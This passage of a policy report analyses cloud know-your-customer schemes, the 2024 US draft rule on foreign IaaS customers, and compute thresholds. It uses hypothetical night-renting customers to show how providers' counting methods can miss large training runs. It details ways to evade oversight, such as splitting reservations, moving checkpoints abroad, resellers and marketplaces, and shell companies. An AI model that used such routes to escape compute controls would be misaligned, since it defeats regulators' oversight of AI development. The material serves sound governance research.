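The American claim rests on the operator's nationality, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues left out of their census and named as a gap. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to fill it with data on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of the projects but 48% of their value. Since about 54% of the world's computing capacity is on American soil, Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States has a possible legal claim over roughly 76% of it:

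0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

This figure is rough because it treats investment as a measure of computing capacity, and Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for 36% of the investment. They also warn that a legal claim isn't the same as control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country.

Renting by the night makes the host country's position weaker than the territorial argument suggests. An audit before training is simple if training starts once, but SMALL starts 60 times, each time from a checkpoint. Japan would have to decide whether each restart counts as the start of training. The team could also avoid the audit by moving its checkpoint to another country between sessions. Japan would then have authority over only the nights spent in Tokyo, whereas the American claim would continue as long as the team stayed with AWS.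 If the team switched to a German provider in Germany, the claim based on AWS's nationality would not cover the new sessions.

### What checks cost small customers

The documented obstacles come mostly from payment systems. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, an independent developer in Latin America says Google's AI Studio rejected a prepaid card, a common way to pay online in the region. An African student complains in *Access fo African Students/users to AI Platforms* that people without credit cards can't use the free offers from AWS, Microsoft and Google. Business Today Kenya's *PayPal and Hetzner squeeze African businesses* reports that PayPal users get stuck when identity verification repeatedly fails. Hetzner, a cheap German host popular with African developers, relies heavily on PayPal for customers in parts of Africa.

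These are individual complaints, and none involves a check meant to control AI training, but they show how an honest customer can fail an identity check. Checking a customer with unfamiliar documents takes about as much work whether the customer spends $1,000 a month or $1 million, so a provider that had to check everyone would have a reason to turn away the smaller customer.

A falling local currency also raises the cost of computing priced in dollars. The Nigerian naira lost around 70% of its value against the dollar between 2020 and 2024, according to Rest of World's *Nigerians Are Building Affordable Alternatives to AWS and Google Cloud* (2025), so a service with the same dollar price cost more than three times as much in naira. AWS has since moved to accept naira, according to TechCabal's *Nigerian cloud providers undeterred by AWS naira payments move as competition intensifies*. This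 helps customers without a dollar card but doesn't protect them from the exchange rate if prices stay in dollars.

Governments could exempt most of these users by checking only those above a high computing threshold. SMALL's combined peak speed is about 1/1,600 of the typical hardware threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and its total computation is less than 1/200 of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Miotti's stricter proposal of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, SMALL would stay below the threshold with 64 H100s but cross it with 102. The typical academic, with four GPUs, would be far below it.

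A high threshold doesn't help with rejected payment cards, which can stop customers before they use any computing time. It also doesn't remove restrictions based on location, such as the licence requirements for five named countries in the US remote-access rule of November 2026.

### Public programmes

Some public bodies pay for researchers' computing. The United Nations Development Programme offered cloud and GPU credits from October 2025 to March 2026 (*AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application*, 2025). One track was for 20 AI ventures that already had customers and needed computing immediately, and the other was for 100 at an earlier stage. These criteria test whether a venture is promising and don't establish who is behind it, but a programme that reads applications and assigns mentors has more chances to notice a false identity than a provider that sees only a card payment.

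UNDP offered credits but no special access to idle machines. A natural extension would be to let foreign researchers use a data centre's spare capacity at night, but there seems to be no public example of such a scheme.

Tsado and Lee doubt that credits are the best use of donors' money. They say credits run out within months and that earlier American programmes often gave them to people who didn't use them. They estimate that $1 million in credits would give ten start-ups five hours a day on an A100 for two years, while the same money spent on GPUs in Africa would support 50% more start-ups, with twice the daily hours, for at least five years. Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which works on such installations, so the comparison needs an independent check.

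The location of GPUs also affects who can oversee them. If Kenya had its own cluster, its government could inspect the machines and the operator's records without asking anyone abroad. The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) suggests that governments hosting commercial data centres reserve part of the capacity for local start-ups and researchers. For countries without the electricity or networks to host a data centre, it recommends sharing computing with neighbours. Researchers would then still use machines in another country, but under an arrangement both governments had agreed to.

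## The 2023 proposal for customer checks by cloud providers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that companies renting out AI chips identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify customers before moving large sums for them. The government could then restrict particular customers. At the time, US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their use over the internet, and no US law required cloud providers to verify customers' identities before renting to them. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they expected American providers to lose business and China to turn to its own chips.

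### The model from banking

US law requires banks to identify each customer, find out who owns or controls a company that opens an account, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, enforces these duties. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and names countries that fail to meet them.

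Egan and Heim also looked at where the banking rules had failed. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements, and compliance was low. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks reported far more, but customers became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums across several days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime in itself.

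Renting chips by the night resembles structuring, in which people split up cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule, because a large total builds up in small daily amounts. The renter may simply want the cheaper hours, but a daily limit would miss the use whatever the motive. Egan and Heim's scheme counts a customer's total, so it is more likely to detect part-time use than a copy of the $10,000 rule would be.

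### Whom providers would check, and what they would report

Egan and Heim suggested that the duty apply above a threshold of total compute, set at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, so that the checks would affect only a handful of developers. Two months later, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) supported the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in an executive order by President Biden that has since been revoked. They calculated that reaching this total in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million, at $5 per chip-hour. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour, it would cost about $190 million.

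The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. The threshold might have to fall if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, or it could rise if society became better at managing the risks. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme.

Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. For customers at that level, the provider would:

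- collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors and board members;
- identify key staff and beneficial owners (people who own at least 25% of the company or have substantial control over it), with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers;
- compare this information with government registries;
- ask in general terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it;
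- watch for use that exceeds the stated project or doesn't fit it.

The provider would keep most of this to itself and tell the government only about customers who matched a "high-risk" profile that the government had defined. Egan and Heim suggest criteria such as being on the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive controlled goods), strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for much more compute than leading models usually need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the customer's access. Egan and Heim also wanted export rules to stop companies on the Entity List from using above-threshold compute without a licence.

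To protect privacy, providers would rely on what they already know from orders and bills: the type and number of chips, the connections between them and the hours of use. They wouldn't inspect code, data or models. As a result, they couldn't easily confirm what a customer says the compute is for, because running a popular model takes a great deal of compute, as training does. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

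### Four roles for a provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Egan and six other researchers later made the identity checks part of a wider set of duties. They gave providers four roles and assessed how well providers could perform each. The last column shows how these roles apply to a customer who rents by the night.

| Role | Feasibility in 2024 | In a nightly rental |
|---|---|---|
| Securing models and data | Adequate against ordinary attackers, not against states | The checkpoint needs protection all day, even while no chips are running |
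| Keeping records | High | Each session adds entries that someone has to add up |
| Verifying identity, type of work and amount of compute | Likely for large customers, but not for details of code or data | The provider can confirm the hours but may misread the pattern |
| Enforcing rules by limiting access | High for an account, not yet possible for a particular model | The provider can refuse the next session |

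Heim and colleagues would often let the provider hold the records until an authority had legal grounds to request them. They would require automatic reports to a government only in some cases, such as very large training runs.

Verification could go further than the 2023 scheme by using programs that try to recognise training from the power chips draw or the data they exchange. In one experiment, such programs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied than the experiment and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

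Part-time use makes such recognition harder. Heim and Egan list regular dips at night as a sign of inference, meaning that a customer is running a finished model, because the model's users are asleep. Interruptions in training are usually less predictable. LARGE stops every morning, so a program that looked only for a daily rhythm could mistake it for inference. The heavy traffic among thousands of chips would still point to training.

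Enforcement is simple because the provider can close the account between sessions. But a customer who has copied the latest checkpoint elsewhere keeps all the training done so far.

### Chip-hours on the bill

Egan and Heim's count works only if providers know how many chip-hours each customer uses, and they know this for spot capacity too. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours, and reserved ones in units from days to months. A customer who rents for short periods can therefore leave a more exact record of use than one who reserves a block and leaves it idle for part of the day.

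The amount of compute used to train a finished model is less certain. Developers try out several versions first, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times what the actual training takes. A customer billed for 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have a model trained with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Work repeated after spot interruptions widens the gap. Because both factors raise a customer's total above the compute used to train its model, providers would check some customers unnecessarily but wouldn't miss any for this reason.

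### Asking for capacity in advance

Egan and Heim conceded that a provider can't always tell beforehand which customers will cross a threshold, because a customer's total computing use becomes clear only as they use the chips. But they expected providers to know in practice, because GPUs were scarce and anyone who needed thousands had to ask early. Developers also wanted their chips in one well-connected cluster, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually went through a sales team. Egan and Heim wrote that access to more than 512 AI chips usually required negotiation.

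Spot capacity removes the first of these reasons, because the chips aren't scarce when a customer rents them. Google Cloud sets no fixed period for spot machines, so it can't tell on the first night whether a customer will stay for one night or 180. Egan and Heim thought that providers' checks on whether they will be paid for large orders might already amount to a kind of KYC check, but a provider has less reason to make those checks when the customer pays by the hour.

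Spot customers still need a quota. LARGE would have to request one for 4,096 chips, and the provider could check the customer then. But the quota limits only how many chips LARGE can use at once and doesn't show how long it will use them, so it fits a threshold based on capacity better than one based on cumulative use.

Small customers who never negotiate only slightly weaken Egan and Heim's argument, because they would take so long to reach the threshold. A customer running 512 H100s continuously would need almost 19 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than 15 years to reach 10²⁶. Reservations on published terms weaken the argument more. AWS's Capacity Blocks allow up to 2,048 H100s, four times the number at which Egan and Heim expected negotiations to start. Running continuously, those chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 141 days. AWS would know the size and dates of each block in advance, but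 it would have to add the blocks together to see the customer's total.

### When a count would notice LARGE

Egan and Heim call for continuous counting but don't say when the count should restart. Without a restart, every steady customer eventually crosses the threshold. A company that ran 1,000 H100s day and night to serve its users would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten months without training anything. Restarting the count at set intervals avoids this, but the length of the interval affects which training runs a provider notices.

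Suppose a provider uses the EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP as its limit, with warnings at 50% and 80%. If it knows that LARGE's chips run at about 40% of their peak speed, it counts 4.7 × 10²² FLOP a night. If it knows only the chip-hours, it may have to assume peak speed, which gives about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP a night.

| Method of counting | At 40% of peak speed | At full peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling year | 50% on night 106, 80% on night 170, limit not reached | 50% on night 43, 80% on night 69, limit on night 86 |
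| Each month, against the full limit | 14% at most | 35% at most |
| Each month, against a twelfth of the limit | Over the monthly limit on night 18 | Over the monthly limit on night 8 |
| A separate reservation every night | 0.5% each | 1.2% each |
| One reservation for all 180 nights | 85% before the first night | 210% before the first night |

A rolling yearly count at 40% of peak triggers the first warning when 59% of the training is done and the second at 94%. If LARGE then lost access because it couldn't pass the checks, it could finish training in ten more nights with a new provider, using about 5% of that provider's limit. Providers would therefore do better to complete the checks at the first warning than to wait for the threshold.

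Counting by calendar year would be worse. If LARGE started on October 1, it would use 43% of the limit by the end of December and 42% in the new year, and neither figure would trigger a warning.

Comparing a customer's monthly use with the full limit is useless here, but comparing it with a twelfth of the limit identifies LARGE in its third week. The lower limit in effect restricts how fast a customer uses compute, so it would also catch anyone who ran about 800 H100s continuously for a single month and then stopped.

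The result of counting by reservation depends on how the customer books. LARGE could book the same training as one six-month reservation or as 180 one-night reservations. With the single reservation, the provider would know in advance that LARGE planned to use about 85% of the limit, but it would never see more than 0.5% in any one-night reservation. Customers can therefore easily evade a count by reservation, even by accident.

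Assuming full speed helps more than most changes to the counting period. With a rolling year, the provider's count would reach the limit on night 86, and the provider would not need to ask the customer anything. But it would also check customers whose real use was less than half the limit.

None of this would matter to LARGE at the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that Egan and Heim supported. Its 180 nights of training would use 8.5% of that amount, and a full year of nights would use 17%. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or above it from the start. That is more plausible at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁵, where LARGE's training reaches 85% of the threshold.

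Heim and Egan proposed two ways to monitor use below the threshold. Every six months, providers would tell the Commerce Department how much compute they had contracted to each part of the world. This could reveal a sudden rise in one country, but LARGE would be only part of the total. Providers would also share information about customers approaching the threshold, to catch anyone who had divided the work among several providers. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let two providers find the customers they shared without showing each other the rest.

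### Resellers and marketplaces

An identity check covers only the account holder. Egan and Heim proposed that providers investigate subletting where relevant, and suggested that the government could look for undisclosed resale, including on the dark web. But a reseller that operates openly and has genuine owners would pass every check, and the provider would still learn nothing about the people using the chips.

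Suppose a reseller rents 4,096 H100s for eight hours every night. It could be serving one customer the size of LARGE or 64 the size of SMALL, with 64 chips each. The provider's bill would be the same in both cases, so the provider could either raise a false alarm about 64 harmless projects or accept the reseller's word and miss LARGE. Only the reseller can tell the difference, so it would have to check and count its own customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that the US draft rule of 2024 included resellers.

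Marketplaces such as Kinesis have the opposite problem, because one customer may use machines from many owners. If 64 owners each supplied 64 chips to LARGE, each would supply only about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP over the 180 nights, just over 1% of the 10²⁵ limit. The marketplace would be the only company that could see the total. Many owners would be ordinary companies with spare servers and no staff for customer checks, which is another reason to place the duty on the marketplace.

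A narrow definition of cloud services leaves another gap. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper by the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticises a US Senate bill for covering only infrastructure as a service (IaaS). IAPS points out that the bill would cover a company that rents bare machines, but not the same company when it trains on a platform that the provider manages. Heim and colleagues would include such platforms if customers have enough freedom to decide what runs on them.

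Even a direct customer may be a front for someone else. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, mentions shell companies, which hide the real owners, and private networks that disguise a user's location. Egan and Heim had hoped that a US requirement for companies to disclose their owners, due to begin in January 2024, would help. They also proposed that government staff investigate the few very large customers directly, but this would be impractical for every company that rents 64 chips at night.

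### Objections and replies

Customer checks could be expensive. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that fighting financial crime cost institutions in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022. They argue that checks by cloud providers would cost less, because banks check every customer and cloud providers would check only those who spend hundreds of millions of dollars. This argument is convincing for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It is weaker for 10²⁵, which costs about $19 million in H100 time at October 2026 prices, and it doesn't apply if a government demands checks on everyone. BSA, a software industry group, asked the Commerce Department in 2024 to limit AI reporting to a very large, defined amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also called for a compute threshold and for checks that didn't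 impose high costs on providers.

Others object that providers already investigate customers who place very large orders. Heim and Egan answer that some companies do only what the law requires and that a common rule would make their reports consistent.

According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), critics consider know-your-customer (KYC) checks by cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues respond that the scheme concerns a few large companies, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. However, Egan and Heim's list of customer information includes the birth dates and home addresses of individual owners and key staff. Relying on bills keeps a customer's model secret, but it doesn't protect these people's privacy.

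Foreign governments may also dislike sending such information to Washington. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French experts warned President Macron about privacy, trade secrets and American dominance. They suggest that AI developers report to their own governments, which would then exchange selected information. Cloud companies would confirm only that a developer had reported.

The remaining objection is that customers will move to providers in countries without checks. Egan and Heim expect data laws and the slower response of distant machines to keep customers where they are in the short term, but they accept that customers would move over time if the United States acted alone. They add that American companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners. They propose that the United States agree on common rules with its allies and, if necessary, withhold chips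 from countries that refuse.

Slow responses matter to a company whose users are waiting for answers, but much less to an overnight training job. Li and colleagues' test job moved between three continents in a day, although always within AWS. Off-peak users have already organised their work so that it can stop in one place and resume in another, which makes them among the customers most able to leave. For a training run of LARGE's size, the main obstacle would be finding thousands of chips elsewhere. Tan warns that foreign data centres might turn to Chinese chips to escape the cost of checking customers, but notes that China currently has few to export.

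### Later versions of the idea

Microsoft had already called for customer checks in May 2023, and Egan and Heim hoped to build on its support. However, a provider can support a rule without adopting the checks voluntarily. In May 2026, Tan wrote that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly for privacy, although they have the technical means to do so. Tan recommends strict checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, with a compliance audit when a renter passes a compute threshold.

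Some researchers have extended customer checks to international agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty on advanced AI and discusses having providers report how much compute developers use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines customer checks with usage logs and inspections of providers' records in a system for halting training above an agreed limit. Inspections would give regulators a way to find out when a provider isn't doing the checks, a problem Egan and Heim had left largely open.

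Avellar and Grunewald (2026) give the most detailed revision in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They separate the identity check from the count of compute. Automated searches of company filings would look for hidden owners before a sale, but Avellar and Grunewald stress that these searches can't serve as continuing monitoring. Independent auditors would confirm that companies had done their checks properly. In a separate audit of cloud providers, the auditors would add up the compute each customer had received during a reporting period. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of all three methods as medium.

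An audit of this kind would add up all of LARGE's nightly sessions at one provider, however many reservations it had made. But with reports only twice a year, the total could arrive after the training had finished. LARGE trains for 180 nights, so if it started on January 1, it would finish on June 29, a day before the first half-year ended.

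## The 2024 US draft rule on foreign cloud customers

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify every foreign customer, however small the account, and to report those who trained certain large models. The draft went further than Egan and Heim's scheme, which would have checked only customers with enough compute to train a leading model. Commerce appears never to have finalised the draft.

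### Two executive orders

The draft rule carries out two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could obtain the records. It directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records about them.

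President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person paid an American provider to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to customers of foreign resellers. Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power over foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

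The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two sets of instructions in one draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

### Which providers and which customers

The draft covers American companies that rent out infrastructure as a service (IaaS), if an American owns the service or it runs on US territory. It can therefore apply to a data centre in Tokyo, depending on the provider's legal form. BIS counts an American company's foreign branch as American, but not its foreign subsidiary. An American company that rented Tokyo machines directly to a team in Nairobi would have to check the team, but a Japanese subsidiary that owned the machines and signed the contract might not. The subsidiary could still count as a foreign reseller if it sold its parent's capacity, but the draft is unclear on this.

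A foreign customer is anyone who isn't a US person. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. An American researcher who rents Tokyo machines from London is not foreign. A foreign developer couldn't avoid the check by registering a company in Delaware, because the provider would also have to look at the company's beneficial owners.

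The draft rule defines IaaS broadly enough to include free trials and "managed" services, where the provider handles part of the setup, as long as customers can run software they choose.

### Identifying the customer

Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification programme. From a foreign customer, it would collect:

- the name, the address and the places from which the customer will use the service;
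- for a company, the jurisdiction where it is organised and the names of its beneficial owners;
- payment details, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access.

Order 13984 also called for national identification numbers. BIS left them out of the draft rule because it considered checking them too burdensome and unnecessary. Providers could verify identity with documents, other methods or both, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer was. BIS estimated that this would take an average of 20 minutes per customer.

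The draft rule would require providers to identify foreign customers from their first account, however small. SMALL, with 64 H100s, and a foreign student using one free GPU would both have to pass the check. BIS also refused to exempt small providers, arguing that hackers could use their servers too.

The identification check would apply equally to spot rentals because it is tied to the account, which a customer keeps after losing a spot machine. SMALL would go through identification before its first night and not again for each of the other 59, although providers would have to recheck customers' information periodically.

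A provider could let a customer use an account, with restrictions or extra monitoring, while still trying to verify the customer's identity. The draft sets no time limit on this stage, which leaves a gap. Providers would have to tell BIS each year which foreign accounts remained unverified and when they would close them, but SMALL needs only 60 nights and could finish before the next report.

### What the access times would show

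The date and time of each access matter most for off-peak use. Order 13984 explicitly calls for recording them, and the draft rule repeats the requirement almost word for word. If the team in Nairobi signed in at 4pm Kenyan time every day to start a job in Tokyo, an investigator could see the pattern in the provider's records. The provider would have to keep those records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

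However, the times of access don't show how long the chips ran. A customer can sign in once and start a job that runs for eight hours. If the provider takes back a spot machine, the log may not show when the session ended, because the customer did nothing to end it. A scheduling program such as SkyNomad would add entries when it tested whether machines were available, even at hours when no training took place. Those entries would carry the IP address of the computer running the program, which might be another rented server.

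An investigator would therefore also need the bills to find out how many chips ran and for how long. The draft doesn't include usage totals in the identification record. Its stated reason for collecting access times is to confirm that the same person still owns or controls the account.

Providers would normally keep these records themselves. Their annual certifications to BIS would describe how they checked customers and detected large training runs, but wouldn't list every customer's hours.

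### Resellers, exemptions and special measures

American resellers would have the same duties as other American providers. An American provider would have to make sure that each of its foreign resellers had its own identification programme, and give BIS a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a foreign reseller hadn't fixed a problem with its programme, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

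A reseller with 4,096 chips would then have to know whether it was serving LARGE or 64 customers the size of SMALL. The American provider would get a description of the reseller's checks, but would learn about an individual customer only if the reseller reported a covered training run.

Providers could be exempted from the identification duties by setting up an approved programme to prevent abuse of their services. The programme would look for and respond to "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. Commerce would consider how well the provider cooperated with law enforcement when deciding on an exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology said in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* that it was working with the Cyber Threat Alliance on options for such programmes.

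An exempt provider would still have to report large training runs, but it wouldn't have to keep a record of access times for all its foreign customers. An exemption could therefore remove the information most useful for noticing nightly rentals.

Commerce could also impose "special measures", which would ban or restrict accounts held by a particular foreign person or by people in a particular country. It could do so only in response to malicious cyber activity, such as a pattern of renting American servers for attacks, and not merely because a customer trained a large model. Before imposing a measure, Commerce would have to weigh the harm to American providers and legitimate business. The measure would last at most 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

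### Which models the reports would cover

The second part of the draft covers large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding weaknesses in software. The draft sets no numerical threshold for "large". BIS planned to publish technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed.

Until Commerce did so, order 14110 set a temporary test. A model met it if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster within a single data centre that had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second.

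| | SMALL | LARGE |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Before the account opens | Before the account opens |
| Share of 10²⁶ operations | 0.04% | 8.5% |
| Rented peak speed as a share of 10²⁰ per second | 0.06% | 4.1% |
| Training report under the temporary test | No | No |

At eight hours a night, LARGE would need almost six years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A customer with 101,000 H100s, enough to meet the speed condition, would reach that total in 86 nights. Such a customer would still appear in the reports despite using the chips part-time, but very few customers could rent that many.

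The speed condition is ambiguous because the order refers to the cluster on which the model "is trained" without saying whether to count all its machines or only those the customer rents. LARGE might rent 4% of a cluster that, as a whole, meets the speed condition. Even if the whole cluster counted, LARGE's total compute would still be too low to meet the test.

Order 14110 used lower and looser limits for AI developers who had to report directly to the government. They had to report a model trained mainly on biological sequence data if its training used more than 10²³ operations, whatever the size of the cluster. LARGE would pass that limit on its third night, while SMALL would never reach it. The temporary test for foreign cloud customers had no separate, lower limit for such models.

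### What a report would contain

A provider would have to report a covered transaction within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to tell the American provider, which would have to pass the report to BIS within 30 days of the transaction.

The report would identify the customer and its owners, with payment details, IP addresses and access times. It would also give:

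- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- the type of chip and other information on training practices;
- how the customer protects the model's weights, and any serious security breaches in the past four years.

A provider can't get most of this information from its bills. A spot customer doesn't commit to a number of nights, so the provider would have to ask the customer for the completion date and total compute, or estimate them. It would have to correct anything that was wrong when it filed the report, but probably not a completion date that slipped later because of interruptions.

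BIS could ask for more information, and the provider would have 15 days to answer. But the draft gives BIS no specific power to stop a training run just because it is large.

### When a provider would know

The duty to report depends on whether a provider has "knowledge", a term BIS borrows from US export rules. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. An authority can infer this awareness if the provider consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

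A provider renting to LARGE could not plausibly claim to believe that the 180 nightly sessions were unrelated jobs. The same account would start thousands of chips every evening, the chips would exchange a great deal of data, and a large checkpoint would remain in storage during the day.

The provider would still need to know that the model met BIS's technical conditions. Suppose BIS had set the limit at 10²⁴ operations, well below the temporary test. If a provider added up LARGE's sessions assuming 40% of peak speed, its total would pass the limit on night 22. If it recognised the work as training, it would have to report by day 37, with 143 nights still to go. If it assumed full peak speed, its total would pass the limit on night 9, but it would know only that the training might be large enough.

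The draft doesn't tell providers to keep such a total, but they would have to describe their procedures and tools for detecting covered training, and a provider with none would have to disclose that. Refusing to add up the bills to avoid learning the answer could count as deliberate avoidance. But a provider that honestly mistook LARGE's daily rhythm for that of a public service running a finished model might have no knowledge of any training.

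BIS asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model. A running total of chip-hours, kept for each customer across all sessions and reservations, would have been a good candidate. Providers would have had a specific sign to look for, and it would have been harder for them to dispute what they knew.

### Whether one spot session would count

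The draft defines a covered transaction as one that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. A transaction is any transfer of value, including payment for a service. One night of spot rental is therefore a transaction, but it is less clear whether it "could result" in the training of a covered model.

Read literally, the phrase could cover almost any rental of AI chips, because any session might be part of a long training run. The knowledge requirement prevents this, since a provider doesn't have to report possibilities it has no reason to suspect. But the rule would be useless for spot rentals if each night were considered separately, because one of LARGE's nights provides 4.7 × 10²² operations, less than 0.05% of 10²⁶.

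Two parts of the draft support counting the nights together. The draft defines a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and doesn't require the process to be continuous. A transaction can also become covered later, if the arrangements change so that it could result in a covered model. In one of BIS's examples, an American company agrees to train a model too small to report, but after training begins it learns something that gives it reason to believe the model will qualify. The transaction is covered from then on. By the same reasoning, a later night could require a report even if LARGE's first night didn't.

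BIS's examples all start from an agreement or investment, and the company involved knows that its partner plans to train a model. None describes a customer who rents machines by the hour without talking to anyone. A provider could argue that each spot request is a new transaction and that the arrangements have not changed.

The draft has a clause against arrangements designed to evade the rules, but the clause mentions only the special measures, not the training reports. The draft has no equivalent of the banking rule against structuring.

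Whether the nights count as one transaction or as separate ones would also affect the penalties. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. If LARGE's 180 nights, which cost about $16 million, were one reportable transaction, the maximum would be about $32 million. If each night were a separate transaction, the maximum would be $250,000 per unreported night, since a night costs about $90,000.

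### Public comments

BIS had already asked for comments in September 2021, when only order 13984 existed, and received 21. Most commenters expected the checks to be expensive. Some warned that experienced hackers would get around the checks, or that foreign customers would move to foreign providers if the US government could restrict their accounts. Others wanted the rules to cover as many services as possible.

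BIS estimated that its 2024 draft rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide partly because BIS didn't know how many companies resold cloud services. Its low estimate covers 25 providers, and its high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, said the draft had "fatal flaws". It warned of harm to a wide range of companies, to users around the world who value the privacy of their data, and to national security itself. The group represents companies that would have to pay for the checks, but the privacy concern doesn't depend on their costs. BIS couldn't reply, as supporters of the 2023 scheme could, that its draft affected only a few very large customers. Providers would have had to record when and from where every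 foreign customer used an account, including researchers who rented a single GPU.

*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American cloud services but argued that the proposed measures wouldn't be effective. This objection is stronger for hackers than for training runs, because a hacker may need only one cheap server under a false name, whereas someone training a large model has to find thousands of chips and pay millions of dollars for them.

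Researchers at CSET called the draft's customer identification requirement an important step despite its limitations, but advised BIS to delay the AI reporting requirement until allies had agreed to complementary rules. Without such rules, off-peak customers could easily move their training to a country that required no reports.

### Status in December 2026

President Trump revoked order 14110 in January 2025, and the AGORA database of AI policy documents lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The revocation removed the order's call for training reports and its specific instruction on foreign resellers. Order 13984 mentions sub-lessees, however, and might support some of the reseller duties.

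Executive Order 13984 outlasted the 2021 change of administration. A presidential message that the U.S. House of Representatives printed as *House Document 119-13* still treated it as part of the response to a continuing emergency. Commerce could in principle finalize the draft rule's customer-check requirements and drop its AI reporting requirements.

There is no sign that the draft rule has been finalized or formally withdrawn. FR Tracker, a site that follows federal rules, shows no matching final rule in its entry *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The entry is incomplete, so this is weak evidence, but the draft seems to be dormant. In November 2026, BIS (2026) instead used export controls to restrict remote access to advanced chips.

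In the meantime, the draft doesn't bind providers, so they decide for themselves how closely to check an ordinary customer. Commenters told BIS in 2021 that providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method but otherwise had no common practice. SMALL might therefore be able to start with little more than a payment card and an approved quota. LARGE would probably have to answer more questions to get 4,096 chips, but mainly so the provider could check whether it could supply them and whether LARGE could pay.

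## Training-compute thresholds in European and Californian law

Laws in the European Union and California attach duties to AI models based on the total compute used to train them. Both laws rely on the developer to calculate that total and act on it, whereas the US draft rule would have relied on cloud providers to notice large training runs.

### The two European thresholds

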